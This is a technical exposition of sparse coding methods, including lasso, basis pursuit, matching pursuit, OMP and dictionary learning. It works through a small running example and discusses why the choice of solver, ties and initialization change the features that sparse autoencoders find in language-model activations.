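The conditions are also sufficient. The objective is convex and the penalty treats each coefficient separately, so a code that passes all m tests is a global minimum.

Suppose now that somebody supplies the support S and the signs s of the active coefficients. The first condition becomes D_Sᵀ(x − D_S a) = λs, a set of ordinary linear equations, and when the atoms in S are independent the solution is

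a = (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹(D_Sᵀx − λs).

This is the least-squares formula with the term λs subtracted. The remaining task in solving the lasso is to find which coefficients are positive, negative or zero. There are 3ᵐ possible patterns, but the optimality conditions determine whether any given one is correct.

Try the pattern one would hope for in the running example, with e1 and e2 active and positive. The formula gives coefficients of 1 − λ each and leaves the error vector λ(1,1,0). Its inner product with d4 is about 1.15λ, which breaks the second condition for every value of λ. So the natural support is never optimal for the lasso, although it is for basis pursuit. For λ below about 0.79 the right pattern includes d4, and the solution is approximately

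z = (1 − 1.27λ, 1 − 1.27λ, 0, 0.46λ).

At λ = 0.25 the lasso solution is (0.68, 0.68, 0, 0.12), with an objective of about 0.435. The objective is 0.4375 for (0.75, 0.75, 0, 0), the code that did much better than soft thresholding in the previous section. The penalty shrinks the coefficients on e1 and e2, which leaves a little of each unexplained, and d4 can cover both remainders with a single coefficient. The coefficient on d4 goes to zero as λ does, but at any positive λ the support contains a wrong atom.

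### Two ways to search for the support

The homotopy method, as described by Mairal and Yu (2012) in *Complexity Analysis of the Lasso Regularization Path*, follows the solution as λ decreases. It starts with λ equal to the largest absolute correlation between x and any atom, where the all-zero code is optimal. As long as the support and signs stay the same, the explicit formula applies and each coefficient changes linearly with λ. An inactive atom joins the support when its correlation with the error vector reaches λ, and an active atom leaves when its coefficient reaches zero. After each such change, the method recomputes the direction in which the coefficients move and continues lowering λ.

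On the running example, d4 joins at λ = 1.15, e1 and e2 join together at λ = 0.79, and the support does not change again as λ falls to zero. The method assumes that atoms join or leave one at a time, which fails even in this small case, so a careful implementation has to handle ties separately. Apart from ties and supports whose atoms are linearly dependent, the procedure takes finitely many steps and gives the exact code for every λ.

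The lasso path has a finite number of straight pieces, but that number can be very large. Mairal and Yu prove that the maximum for m atoms is (3ᵐ + 1)/2. The running example has three pieces, while the maximum is 41 for four atoms and about 1.7 billion for twenty. Their worst-case construction adds one atom and one dimension at a time. Each new atom is a short vector that points mostly along the old data, so it joins only after the old path is complete. Its coefficient then overshoots, and the other coefficients retrace their path back to zero and repeat it with opposite signs. Each added atom therefore roughly triples the number of pieces.

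I doubt anyone will meet such a path by accident.

 

Mairal and Yu note that in practice the number of pieces seems to grow only in proportion to the size of the problem. Their construction also needs atoms of very unequal length, which the convention of length-1 atoms rules out. More generally, Li and Singer (2018) prove in *The Well Tempered Lasso* that the number of pieces is polynomial in the size of the problem if the data contain even a tiny amount of random noise. A user who can accept near-optimal codes needs far fewer pieces, since Mairal and Yu show that a path within a relative tolerance ε of optimal takes on the order of 1/√ε.

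Iterative soft thresholding fixes λ and improves a single code step by step. Several groups proposed versions of it independently, among them Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol (2004), in *An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint*. Each step has two parts:

- Move z to z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz), an ordinary gradient-descent step on the squared error with step size η.
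- Soft-threshold the result at ηλ.

If η is at most 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of DDᵀ, the objective never increases and the codes converge to a minimizer. That eigenvalue is 2 in the running example, so η = 1/2 works. Starting from zero with λ = 0.25, the first step gives about (0.38, 0.38, 0, 0.45). The second step gives e3 a small negative coefficient, which later steps remove. Close to the solution, each additional decimal digit takes about 24 steps, and no finite number of steps gives the exact answer.

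This is gradient descent with a thresholding step added, so it has a step size and a stopping rule, as SAE training does. But it keeps the dictionary fixed, fits only the code of one activation, and uses no random draws.

A solver can use a certificate to decide when to stop. For any w whose inner products with the atoms all lie between −λ and λ, every code has a lasso objective of at least ⟨w, x⟩ − ½‖w‖². Scaling down the current error vector gives such a w. For the code (0.75, 0.75, 0, 0) at λ = 0.25, the resulting lower bound is about 0.386, so the code's objective is at most 0.051 above the minimum. The true excess is about 0.002. The difference between a code's objective and its lower bound is called the duality gap, and a solver can run until this gap is as small as the user likes.

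Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, applied the lasso objective to language-model activations, with nonnegative coefficients and an iterative solver. They wanted to measure how many features are active at once, but found that the number of nonzero coefficients was not a robust measure. On synthetic data, it exceeded the true number of active features. Stopping the solver early could cause this, as the brief appearance of e3 suggests. The lasso itself could also cause it, since its exact optimum in the running example has three active atoms, although only two generated x.

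### When the starting point matters

On a convex objective, every run of gradient descent that converges to a minimizer reaches the same lowest value, wherever it starts. Moving straight from any non-optimal code toward a better one lowers the objective immediately, so no local minimum is worse than the global minimum.

The code itself can differ between solvers and starting points. Suppose the dictionary contains the same atom twice, x equals this atom, and λ = 0.25. At the optimum the two coefficients add up to 0.75, but any split into nonnegative parts gives the same reconstruction and penalty. Iterative soft thresholding with η = 1/2 goes from (0, 0) to (0.375, 0.375) and from (0.5, 0) to (0.625, 0.125), and in both cases it stays there. A solver that starts at zero and updates one coefficient at a time gives the whole 0.75 to whichever copy comes first in the dictionary.

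Ties between identical atoms do little harm to interpretation, since both copies would get the same label, but ties can also occur between different explanations. For example, suppose four atoms tilt from the vertical by the same angle, toward north, south, east and west, and x points straight up. The north and south atoms together reproduce x, and so do the east and west atoms, with the same objective value. Every weighted average of the two codes is also optimal.

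Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, shows how much lasso solutions can differ for the same data. The lasso has either one solution or infinitely many. All solutions give the same reconstruction Dz and, for positive λ, the same sum of absolute coefficients, and no atom has a positive coefficient in one solution and a negative coefficient in another. The support can still differ. In an example with ten atoms in five dimensions, two algorithms returned optimal codes for the same data, one with four active atoms and the other with three. Tibshirani also shows how to use linear programs to compute each coefficient's range across all solutions. An interpretability researcher could use these ranges to identify the atoms that are active in every optimal code.

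His condition for uniqueness is that the atoms are in general position. This means that in any selection of atoms and their negatives that doesn't include both an atom and its own negative, no two coincide, no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on up to affine subspaces of dimension d − 1. If this holds, the lasso has exactly one solution for every x and every positive λ. Duplicate atoms violate the condition, and so do the four leaning atoms, which lie in one horizontal plane. The running dictionary satisfies it, and a dictionary with entries drawn from any continuous distribution satisfies it with probability one. *The Generalized Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Ali and Tibshirani, 2018) extends the result to penalties on linear combinations of the coefficients.

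A trained dictionary is presumably in general position too, because an exact coincidence among its atoms would be very unlikely. For such a dictionary, the lasso code depends only on x, D and λ. But general position rules out only exact coincidences, so two atoms a millionth of a degree apart satisfy it, and the lasso then has a unique solution that may be very hard to find.

### Optimal codes and true codes

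The certificate (1, 1, −0.5) proves that no exact code of x has a smaller sum than e1 + e2, but it doesn't prove that the network built x that way. If the network had instead used the other two-atom code, √3·d4 − e3, basis pursuit would still return e1 + e2, the unique optimum, with the same certificate, and so misidentify the atoms the network used.

To conclude that a solver has found the true code, one needs a recovery guarantee, a theorem that starts from an assumption about where x came from. The best-known one for basis pursuit uses the mutual coherence μ. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, show that if x is an exact combination of s atoms with

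s < ½(1 + 1/μ),

then this code is the only solution of basis pursuit and also the sparsest code of x.

The proof uses the fact that any other exact code differs from the true one by a nonzero vector n with Dn = 0. Taking the inner product of Dn with atom i shows that nᵢ must cancel the overlaps from the other entries, so |nᵢ| is at most μ times the sum of their absolute values. Rearranging gives |nᵢ| ≤ μ‖n‖₁/(1 + μ). The s entries on the true support therefore make up at most a fraction sμ/(1 + μ) of ‖n‖₁, which is less than half under the stated condition. Adding n to the true code can lower the sum of absolute entries on the support by less than half of ‖n‖₁, but raises it elsewhere by more than half, so every other exact code has a larger sum.

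In the running example, μ is 0.58 and the bound is about 1.37, so the theorem covers only codes with one active atom. Basis pursuit still finds e1 + e2. No theorem could cover all codes with two active atoms in this dictionary, because x has two such codes and a solver can return only one.

As with thresholding, the theorem falls short at language-model scale even in the best case. With 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the Welch bound gives

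μ ≥ √(3328 / (768 × 4095)) ≈ 0.033,

so ½(1 + 1/μ) is at most about 15.9 and the theorem covers at most 15 active atoms. An SAE experiment of this size, which a later section describes, uses 40. To cover 40 active atoms with a dictionary of 4,096, the activations would need about 2,500 entries, and the atoms would have to be spread out as evenly as geometry allows.

Learned dictionaries are far less even than that. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) attributes this partly to most SAEs allowing only nonnegative coefficients, which often leads them to learn an atom and its approximate opposite as separate features. The absolute inner product of such a pair is close to 1, so the coherence theorem covers at most one active atom. This defect is partly an artefact of the theorem, which allows coefficients of either sign, whereas a solver restricted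 to nonnegative coefficients cannot swap an atom for its opposite.

The restricted isometry property is a less wasteful condition. A dictionary has it at order k, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most k nonzero entries. In words, any k atoms behave almost as if they were perpendicular. If this holds at order 2s with δ below 1, two different codes with s active atoms can never produce the same activation, because their difference has at most 2s nonzero entries and D cannot send it to zero. With δ below a smaller fixed constant, basis pursuit recovers every such code. Random dictionaries satisfy the condition for s nearly proportional to d, well past the √d limit of coherence arguments.

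The restricted isometry property is hard to verify. For s = 40, one would have to examine every set of 80 atoms, and a dictionary of 4,096 atoms has about 10¹⁷⁰ such sets. Disproving the property can be much easier, because δ is at least as large as the largest absolute inner product between two atoms. A single pair of near-duplicate atoms therefore rules it out at every order.

Nelson and colleagues propose an approximate version of the condition, which requires the inequality only for the union of any two supports that the SAE produces on the data. This is easy to measure. They prove that, under further assumptions about how varied the supports are, the condition makes the dictionary and codes nearly the same from one training run to the next, and they report that dictionaries learned in practice satisfy it approximately. They also prove that a stable dictionary is not enough by itself,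 because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well and still give different supports. Their condition is much more realistic than the classical one, but it covers only the supports that the encoder chose, so it offers less assurance about a solver that might choose others.

### Inexact data

The results so far assume that the solver has the exact values of D and x. Computers store rounded ones. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The extended Smale's 9th problem*, study algorithms that can request the data to as many digits as they like, but never get the exact values. For every whole number K above 2, they construct a class of basis pursuit problems, and likewise of lasso problems, with three properties:

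- No algorithm returns a minimizer correct to K digits on every problem in the class, and a randomized algorithm cannot do so with probability above one half.
- Some algorithm always gets K − 1 digits, but no time limit holds for the whole class.
- An algorithm can get K − 2 digits in polynomial time.

The first two results hold even for problems that are well-conditioned by the standard measures, and none of the results depends on whether P equals NP.

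The basic difficulty appears in a problem with two nonnegative coefficients, z₁ and z₂, where the goal is to minimize z₁ + z₂ subject to a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ = 1. If a₁ and a₂ differ, the solution puts all the weight on the coefficient with the larger multiplier, however small the difference. When a₁ and a₂ both equal 1, either answer is correct, but an algorithm has to stop after reading finitely many digits, and those digits are also consistent with either number being slightly larger. The correct answers in those two cases are about 1.4 apart, so whatever the algorithm returns is wrong for at least one of them.

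Bastounis and colleagues ran this problem in MATLAB, with a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 1 − δ. The default linear programming solver was right for δ down to 2⁻²⁴. At 2⁻²⁶, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, it put all the weight on the wrong coefficient and reported success. The result met the solver's success criterion because the objective was within about 10⁻⁸ of the minimum, but a near-optimal objective does not imply that the code is near the optimal code.

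The lasso test by Bastounis and colleagues is closer to what a learned dictionary might contain. It has two atoms, scaled to equal length, and x equals one of them before scaling. With the atoms about one degree apart, MATLAB's lasso function at its default settings returned a code with an error of 0.68 and no warning. A stricter tolerance fixed this. With the atoms closer still, at δ = 2⁻¹⁵, the solver took 23 minutes to reach the right answer, and at 2⁻²⁰ it had produced nothing after 12 hours. Bastounis and colleagues also found frequent failures on random problems, but those had d = 1, where all atoms are multiples of each other, so they are weak evidence about dictionaries in hundreds of dimensions.

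Another theorem shows that, for suitable classes of problems, no algorithm can always determine whether a given solver's output is correct to K digits, even with access to a close approximation of the true solution. This is consistent with the existence of certificates, because a certificate of exact optimality requires some inner products to equal 1 exactly. Finitely many digits cannot confirm that, though they can confirm that the objective is within a small tolerance of its minimum.

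Bastounis and colleagues also explain why the methods work as well as they do. They relax the basis pursuit constraint Dz = x to ‖x − Dz‖ ≤ δ and consider dictionaries with the robust nullspace property, which is related to restricted isometry. If x is within δ of a sufficiently sparse combination of atoms, an algorithm can compute a minimizer in polynomial time to within a constant multiple of δ. No algorithm can always do better than about δ/2, but the usual recovery theorems already allow an error proportional to δ, so this limit is not a significant loss. The constant depends on the dictionary and grows as two atoms approach each other. If a learned dictionary contains near-duplicate atoms, a convex solver can therefore still give a reliable reconstruction, but which of the two atoms it marks as active may depend on the solver's tolerance.

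## Matching pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit: choosing one atom at a time

Basis pursuit and the lasso solve for all the coefficients at once, to a precision the user must choose. A greedy method chooses one atom, computes what that atom leaves unexplained, then chooses the next. Signal processing researchers adopted this approach after Mallat and Zhang (1993) introduced matching pursuit in *Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries*. Statisticians already had a closely related method called projection pursuit.

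### Matching pursuit

The method starts with the code z = 0 and the residual r = x. The residual is the part of the activation that the code doesn't yet explain. Each step then does three things:

- Correlate: compute the inner product of r with every atom.
- Select: take the atom dᵢ whose inner product is largest in absolute value.
- Subtract: add ⟨dᵢ, r⟩ to the coefficient zᵢ and take ⟨dᵢ, r⟩dᵢ away from r.

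Since dᵢ has length 1, subtracting ⟨dᵢ, r⟩dᵢ from the residual r leaves the shortest residual that any multiple of dᵢ can, and it reduces the squared error by ⟨dᵢ, r⟩². The user chooses when to stop, usually after a fixed number of steps or once the residual is short enough.

In the running example, d4 has the largest correlation with x = (1,1,0), so it is the first choice, with coefficient 2/√3. The residual is (1/3, 1/3, −2/3). Its largest correlation in absolute value is with e3, and subtracting −2/3 times e3 leaves (1/3, 1/3, 0). This is x again at a third of its length, so the next two steps choose d4 and e3 again, and so do the two after that. The contributions to d4 add up as

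(2/√3)(1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …),

which tends to √3, while the coefficient on e3 tends to −1. Matching pursuit approaches the exact code √3·d4 − e3 forever without reaching it, although it had found both atoms after two steps.

The repetition arises because each residual is perpendicular to the atom just chosen but not necessarily to earlier ones. Subtracting e3 brings back some overlap with d4, which the next step has to remove.

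### Refitting after every choice

Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad (1993), in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, changed the third step. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) selects atoms by the same rule, but after each selection it recomputes all the coefficients by least squares on the atoms chosen so far. The residual is then perpendicular to every chosen atom, so OMP never picks an atom twice. After k steps, it has chosen k different atoms and done k least-squares fits. If the dictionary spans the whole space and OMP isn't stopped early, the residual is zero after at most d steps.

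OMP can compute each refit from the previous one. Pati and colleagues split the new atom into the part that the earlier atoms explain and a remainder γ. The new atom's coefficient is its inner product with the residual divided by ‖γ‖², and the earlier coefficients change to compensate for the overlap. In the running example, OMP also starts with d4 and then selects e3. The remainder is γ = e3 − d4/√3, with squared length 2/3. The inner product of e3 with the residual is −2/3, so e3 gets the coefficient −1, and the coefficient on d4 rises from 2/√3 to √3. The residual is now zero, so OMP has found in two steps the code that matching pursuit only approaches.

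The refits take little computation. With 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions and k = 32, most of the work is in the 32 rounds of correlations, which take about two million multiplications each. Even so, OMP doesn't always need less computation than matching pursuit. Pati and colleagues compared the two on a dictionary of 351 wavelets, which are short wave-like pulses of different widths and positions. For one signal, OMP needed far fewer steps but three to eight times as much computation to reach a given error. For another, built from three of the wavelets, OMP finished in three steps, and matching pursuit needed about twenty times as much computation.

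### Why the result need not be the best k-atom code

OMP computes the best possible coefficients for the atoms it has chosen, but when k ≥ 2 it may choose a poor set of atoms. For k = 1 its choice is optimal, because a single atom d leaves a squared error of ‖x‖² − ⟨d, x⟩² and OMP picks the atom with the largest |⟨d, x⟩|.

The vector x = (1, b, 0), with b between 0 and 1, equals e1 + b·e2. Its correlation with d4 is (1 + b)/√3, which exceeds its correlation with e1 when b is greater than √3 − 1, or about 0.73. At b = 0.74, OMP therefore picks d4 first, then e3, and refits to about 1.51·d4 − 0.87·e3. This leaves a squared error of about 0.034, whereas e1 and e2 would have represented x exactly.

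For this x, the best single atom is d4, but the best pair is e1 and e2, which excludes d4. Any method that only adds atoms must miss one of these two optima, however well its selection rule is designed. OMP cannot delete atoms, so after a wrong first choice it can only add more atoms to repair the error.

### A problem and a procedure

OMP fits all three readings of "closed form" better than the singular value decomposition does. As long as the sequence of selections stays the same, the code is a fixed linear function of x, given by the least-squares formula on the chosen atoms. Comparisons between inner products determine which formula applies, so OMP is an explicit expression except at ties. It also ends after a known number of steps and, with a rule for breaking ties, gives one output.

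Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, write that sparse recovery "lacks a closed-form solution" and cite Natarajan's hardness proof. This claim is fair if it means that, assuming P ≠ NP, no fast formula always finds the best k-atom code. OMP is a fast formula for a different quantity, which seems to have no description shorter than OMP's list of steps.

Unlike OMP, which is defined by its procedure, basis pursuit specifies an objective and leaves the choice of solver open. Tropp (2004) also draws this distinction in *Greed is Good*. If two basis pursuit solvers return different codes, comparing their sums of absolute coefficients shows whether one is worse, and a certificate can prove that the other is optimal. No score can settle which of two differing OMP implementations is correct, so someone has to compare the atoms they selected and find where the selections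 first differ.

For the same reason, changing OMP's selection rule produces a different method with different outputs, not a more accurate solver for the same problem. Orthogonal least squares, for example, looks almost identical to OMP on paper, but it selects the atom that would leave the smallest error after the refit, instead of the atom with the largest correlation before it. *Joint k-step analysis of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit and Orthogonal Least Squares* (Soussen, Gribonval and colleagues, 2011) proves that for some dictionaries OMP never recovers certain supports, which cannot happen with orthogonal least squares.

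### Greedy pursuit as optimization

Each step of matching pursuit does, however, minimize the squared error ½‖x − p‖² along one atom, where p = Dz is the current reconstruction. The gradient of this error with respect to p is −r, so correlating the atoms with the residual finds the atom along which the error falls fastest. The subtraction step then moves to the lowest point along that atom, which has an explicit formula because the error is quadratic.

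*A Unified Optimization View on Generalized Matching Pursuit and Frank-Wolfe* (Locatello, Khanna and colleagues, 2017) connects matching pursuit with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 method for minimizing a smooth convex function over a bounded set. Both algorithms select the atom that best matches the negative gradient. Frank-Wolfe may only use weighted averages of atoms, so it moves part of the way toward the selected atom. Matching pursuit may use any weighted sum, so it moves along the atom by whatever amount most reduces the error. If all of Frank-Wolfe's atoms are multiplied by α, its iterates approach those of matching pursuit as α grows, with a gap proportional to 1/α.

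Matching pursuit is just as closely linked to coordinate descent, which changes one variable at a time. The slope of ½‖x − Dz‖² with respect to the coefficient zᵢ is −⟨dᵢ, r⟩. Matching pursuit picks the coefficient with the steepest slope and sets it to its best value with the others held fixed. This is steepest coordinate descent on the code. Locatello, Raj and colleagues (2018) analyse the two methods together in *On Matching Pursuit and Coordinate Descent* and obtain convergence rates for both.

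Seen this way, matching pursuit minimizes an objective with no sparsity term, and most of the codes that minimize it use every atom. The code stays sparse because, by convention, the method starts from z = 0 and stops early. The starting point affects the answer, as it did for gradient descent on the same objective. In the running example, starting from z = (1,0,0,0) leaves a residual of (0,1,0), so the first step selects e2 and reaches the natural code e1 + e2 exactly. Starting from z = 0, the method instead tends to √3·d4 − e3. Papers usually don't report the initialization because zero is the standard choice.

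The optimization reading also guarantees how fast the error falls. For each unit vector r, take the largest absolute inner product between r and an atom, and let I be the smallest of these values over all r. Every step multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − I². For the running dictionary I² is 1/3, so each step leaves at most two thirds of the squared error. From x = (1,1,0) each step leaves only a third, so the squared error falls from 2 to 2/3 to 2/9. Locatello, Khanna and colleagues prove that the error also shrinks by at least a constant factor per step for other smooth objectives that are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upward at least as fast as some parabola in every direction. For smooth objectives that are only convex, they prove a slower rate, with an error after t steps of at most a constant divided by t. Neither result requires the atoms to have low coherence. Adding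 near-duplicate atoms doesn't weaken the bound on the squared error, because adding an atom can never make I smaller.

But the bound is weak in high dimensions. If the dictionary consists of the 512 coordinate directions, I² is 1/512, and the bound guarantees only that 32 steps remove at least about 6% of the squared error. The bound also covers only the reconstruction error, which can fall even when the chosen atoms are wrong, as the running example shows.

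Matching pursuit run to convergence is an ordinary descent method on an easy problem. But a user who wants 32 atoms stops long before convergence, and the objective alone doesn't determine the code at that point. For OMP with a fixed k, it is probably more useful to think of the method as a closed-form decomposition than as an optimization, because that identifies the dictionary, k and the rule for ties as what someone needs to reproduce the output. Under either view, it takes a recovery theorem to justify believing that the selected atoms are the correct ones.

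### Tropp's exact recovery condition

Suppose that x is an exact combination of the atoms in a true support S, and that these atoms are linearly independent. OMP goes wrong as soon as some atom ψ outside S correlates with the residual at least as strongly as every true atom does. To see when this can happen, approximate ψ by the true atoms as well as least squares allows, and call the coefficients aᵢ. What the approximation leaves over is perpendicular to all the true atoms. It is also perpendicular to the residual, which is itself a combination of true atoms until OMP makes its first mistake. Hence

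⟨ψ, r⟩ = Σ aᵢ⟨dᵢ, r⟩,

and this is at most Σ|aᵢ| times the largest true correlation. If Σ|aᵢ| is below 1, ψ can never win. The exact recovery condition of Tropp requires this for every atom outside S:

max ‖(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹D_Sᵀψ‖₁ < 1.

When it holds, OMP selects an atom in S at every step, so it finds all of them in |S| steps.

The same condition guarantees that basis pursuit finds the true code. In any other exact code, we can replace each atom outside S with its least-squares approximation by the atoms in S. The combination still equals x, because x lies in the span of the atoms in S, and the sum of absolute coefficients is smaller. The true code therefore has the smallest sum of any exact code.

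In the running example, the best approximation of d4 by e1 and e2 is (e1 + e2)/√3, so Tropp's quantity is 2/√3, about 1.15, and the condition fails. OMP therefore violates no guarantee when it returns √3·d4 − e3. If the network had used d4 and e3 instead, the condition would also fail, because approximating e1 gives a quantity of about 1.37. The condition had to fail for both supports, because if it held for either one, OMP and basis pursuit would both return the code on that support, and they return different codes.

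Testing the condition requires the true support, which is what the researcher is looking for. Tropp gets around this by showing that every support of s atoms passes if s < ½(1 + 1/μ), the coherence bound already given for basis pursuit. He also gives a sharper test based on cumulative coherence. This quantity, μ₁(s), is the largest total of absolute inner products between one atom and s others, and every support of s atoms passes if

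μ₁(s − 1) + μ₁(s) < 1.

Cumulative coherence can improve greatly on the coherence bound when the overlaps between atoms shrink quickly. In Tropp's example of an infinite sequence of atoms, two atoms j places apart have inner product (1/5)ʲ. The coherence bound covers up to two active atoms, while cumulative coherence covers any finite number.

Using μ₁(s) doesn't help with a learned dictionary that has near-duplicates, because μ₁(s) is never smaller than μ. The exact recovery condition for a particular support S is easier to satisfy, because two nearly identical atoms affect it only if at least one of them belongs to S. Computing it for each support that a solver returns would take only one small least-squares fit per remaining atom. A value below 1 would mean that OMP and basis pursuit give the same code for that reconstruction, but it wouldn't show that the network used those atoms.

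Real activations are almost never exact combinations of a few atoms. For inexact combinations, Tropp proves that if μ₁(k) is at most 1/3, OMP's error after k steps is at most √(1 + 6k) times the smallest possible error with k atoms. Even if a dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions reached the Welch bound, this guarantee would apply only up to k = 8, where it allows an error seven times the smallest possible. It would not cover the k = 32 typical of language-model work.

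If all codes with s atoms are unique and a support of that size fails the condition, Tropp's partial converse implies that OMP misses some activations built on that support. It may still recover others. On the support {e1, e2}, for example, OMP recovers 1·e1 + b·e2 for every positive b below 0.73, because it selects e1 first and then only has to find e2. *Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS* (2014) proves a related general result, that the coherence requirement becomes weaker when the nonzero coefficients decay in size. Thresholding's guarantee, by contrast, is broadest for equal coefficients. OMP can handle unequal coefficients because it removes a strong feature before it looks for a weak one.

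### Three solvers on one activation

The three solvers covered so far decompose x = (1,1,0) in three different ways. In the table, one-step thresholding keeps two atoms, refits, and breaks its tie in favour of the lower index, while OMP runs for two steps.

| Solver | Code on (e1, e2, e3, d4) | Squared error | Sum of absolute coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step thresholding | (0.5, 0, 0, 0.87) | 0.5 | 1.37 |
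| Basis pursuit | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| OMP | (0, 0, −1, 1.73) | 0 | 2.73 |

These methods are all deterministic, so each returns the same code every time. But the codes from basis pursuit and OMP share no atoms here, even though both are exact and as sparse as possible. A researcher who had labelled the atoms would report two features using one solver, and a compound feature minus one of its components using the other. Rerunning either solver would not help decide which description is better. Determinism prevents disagreement between seeds, but the choice of solver can change the result just as much.

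The e3 in OMP's code is somewhat suspect, because the third coordinate of x is zero and OMP uses e3 only to cancel what d4 put there. Sturm, Shynk and colleagues (2008), in *Dark Energy in Sparse Atomic Estimations*, studied this effect in audio, where matching pursuit can place atoms in the silence before a sound and then add others to cancel them. They measured how much each new atom overlaps with the approximation already built, counting both reinforcement and cancellation. Over ten signals and a dictionary of short windowed oscillations, the total overlap was between 36% and 50% of the signal's energy, with white noise the highest. They continued until the squared error was a millionth of its original value, so the result for a code with only 32 atoms could be quite different. Their warning that some atoms may not be real features of the signal still applies to activations, particularly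 for atoms with negative coefficients.

### Ties and small changes

At b = 0.73, OMP codes (1, b, 0) as e1 + 0.73·e2. At b = 0.74, it uses d4 and e3 instead, so a change of 0.01 in one entry replaces the whole support. Basis pursuit returns e1 + b·e2 at both values, because the certificate (1, 1, −0.5) is valid for every positive b.

Some jumps are unavoidable for any solver that limits the number of atoms. Tropp points out that the best k-atom approximation is a discontinuous function of the input. With k = 1, the true optimum switches from e1 to d4 at the same b ≈ 0.73. With k = 2, the best code changes smoothly at that point, so the greedy procedure causes the jump.

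A symmetric dictionary can produce exact ties for a whole range of inputs. Once OMP has chosen d4 and e3, the residual is perpendicular to both, so it is a multiple of (1, −1, 0), and its correlations with e1 and e2 have equal size. The same tie occurs for every activation that still has some error at this stage. For (1, 0.74, 0), the third step gives either 0.26·e1 − 0.74·e3 + 1.28·d4 or −0.26·e2 − e3 + 1.73·d4, and in a computer, rounding may decide which. Tropp notes that OMP has no provision for ties, and his analysis assumes that it always chooses the wrong atom when one occurs.

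The sign convention also affects the result. Classical OMP selects the atom with the largest absolute correlation. Costa and colleagues, who build matching pursuit into a trained autoencoder, select the largest signed correlation, so atoms that point away from the residual are not eligible. With this rule, OMP still selects d4 first on the running example, then adds e1 and e2 in some order. The third refit sets the coefficient on d4 to zero and returns the natural code. Plain matching pursuit with the same rule stops at (1/3, 1/3, 0, 1.15) with a squared error of 0.44, because it never revises the coefficient on d4 and no atom has a positive correlation with the residual. Locatello, Raj and colleagues rule this out in their analysis by assuming that the dictionary contains the negative of every atom.

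Matching pursuit is also sensitive in a subtler way, and *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions* (Davis, Mallat and Zhang, 1994) describes matching pursuits as chaotic maps. The map takes a residual, performs one step, and rescales the new residual to length 1. *Adaptive greedy approximations* proves that this map is chaotic for a particular dictionary in a low-dimensional space, and its numerical results suggest similarly irregular behaviour in higher dimensions.

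In the running example, a small difference between two coordinates eventually changes which atom matching pursuit selects. From (1.001, 1, 0), the method alternates between d4 and e3, and each pair of steps shrinks the part of the residual that the first two coordinates share to a third of its size. The difference of 0.001 between them stays the same because it is perpendicular to both atoms. By the thirteenth step, it is large enough relative to the shared part that the method selects e1. From (1, 1.001, 0), the first twelve choices are identical and the thirteenth is e2. The residual is only about 0.002 long by then, so the different choices hardly affect the code. The harm would be greater for an activation that has two nearly equal candidates at the first or second step, where the coefficients are still large.

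## Learning the dictionary by stochastic gradient descent: why the start matters

The solvers described so far take the dictionary D as given. When D is also unknown, the objective is no longer convex, and gradient descent can end at different dictionaries depending on its starting values, which are usually random.

### Two unknowns that multiply each other

The objective is not convex in the dictionary and codes together, as an example with two activations, (1,0) and (0,1), and two atoms shows. One exact solution uses the atoms (1,0) and (0,1), with the codes (1,0) and (0,1). A second swaps the order of the atoms and the entries of each code. If the objective were convex, the point halfway between these solutions would also be exact. But averaging them makes both atoms and both codes equal to (1/2, 1/2), so Dz is (1/2, 1/2) for each activation and the total squared error is 1.

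The problem is convex in each factor separately. With D fixed, finding the codes is a lasso problem. With the codes fixed, finding D is a least-squares problem, which stays convex if atoms may have any length up to 1. A method that alternates between the two therefore solves an easy problem at every step, but it can still get stuck at a partial optimum, where changing either D or the codes alone doesn't help but changing both together might.

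For an SAE, the two unknowns are the encoder weights and the decoder weights. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified version of the SAE loss is likewise convex in each when the other is fixed, as long as each SAE neuron keeps responding to the same features. The simplified loss counts only inputs in which a single feature is present, and the proof that it approximates the real loss requires features so rare that, on average, at most one is present per input. SAEs for language models typically use dozens of atoms per activation, so the results below are more useful for illustrating what can go wrong than for predicting how often it does.

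### Which differences between runs matter

Reordering the atoms, as in the first example, changes nothing that a researcher cares about. A dictionary of 4,096 atoms has 4,096! orderings, a number with about 13,000 digits, and all of them fit equally well. If coefficients may be negative, one can also reverse any atom along with its coefficients. Nelson and colleagues therefore count two SAEs as the same if reordering and sign changes bring both their atoms and their codes into approximate agreement. (With nonnegative codes, reversing an atom does matter, because its coefficient cannot change sign to compensate.)

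Researchers usually pair the atoms of two dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm so that differences in order don't count. The algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total cosine similarity, which for atoms of length 1 is their inner product. Any differences that remain after pairing are real differences between the dictionaries. For example, one run may have an atom with no counterpart in the other, or a single atom for two features that the other run represents with separate atoms.

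### One neuron for two features

Tang and colleagues give a small example of the second kind. The two features are (1,0) and (0,1), each appearing alone, and the SAE has two neurons. Only the neuron with the larger input may fire, and only if that input is positive. The best arrangement assigns one neuron to each feature and has zero loss. Suppose instead that the encoder and decoder are

W = [1 1; 0 0] and D = [1/2 0; 1/2 0],

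where the semicolon separates rows. The first neuron has input 1 for both features and reconstructs each as (1/2, 1/2). The second has input 0 for both and never fires, so it is a dead neuron. Each feature contributes a squared error of 1/2, and the loss is 1.

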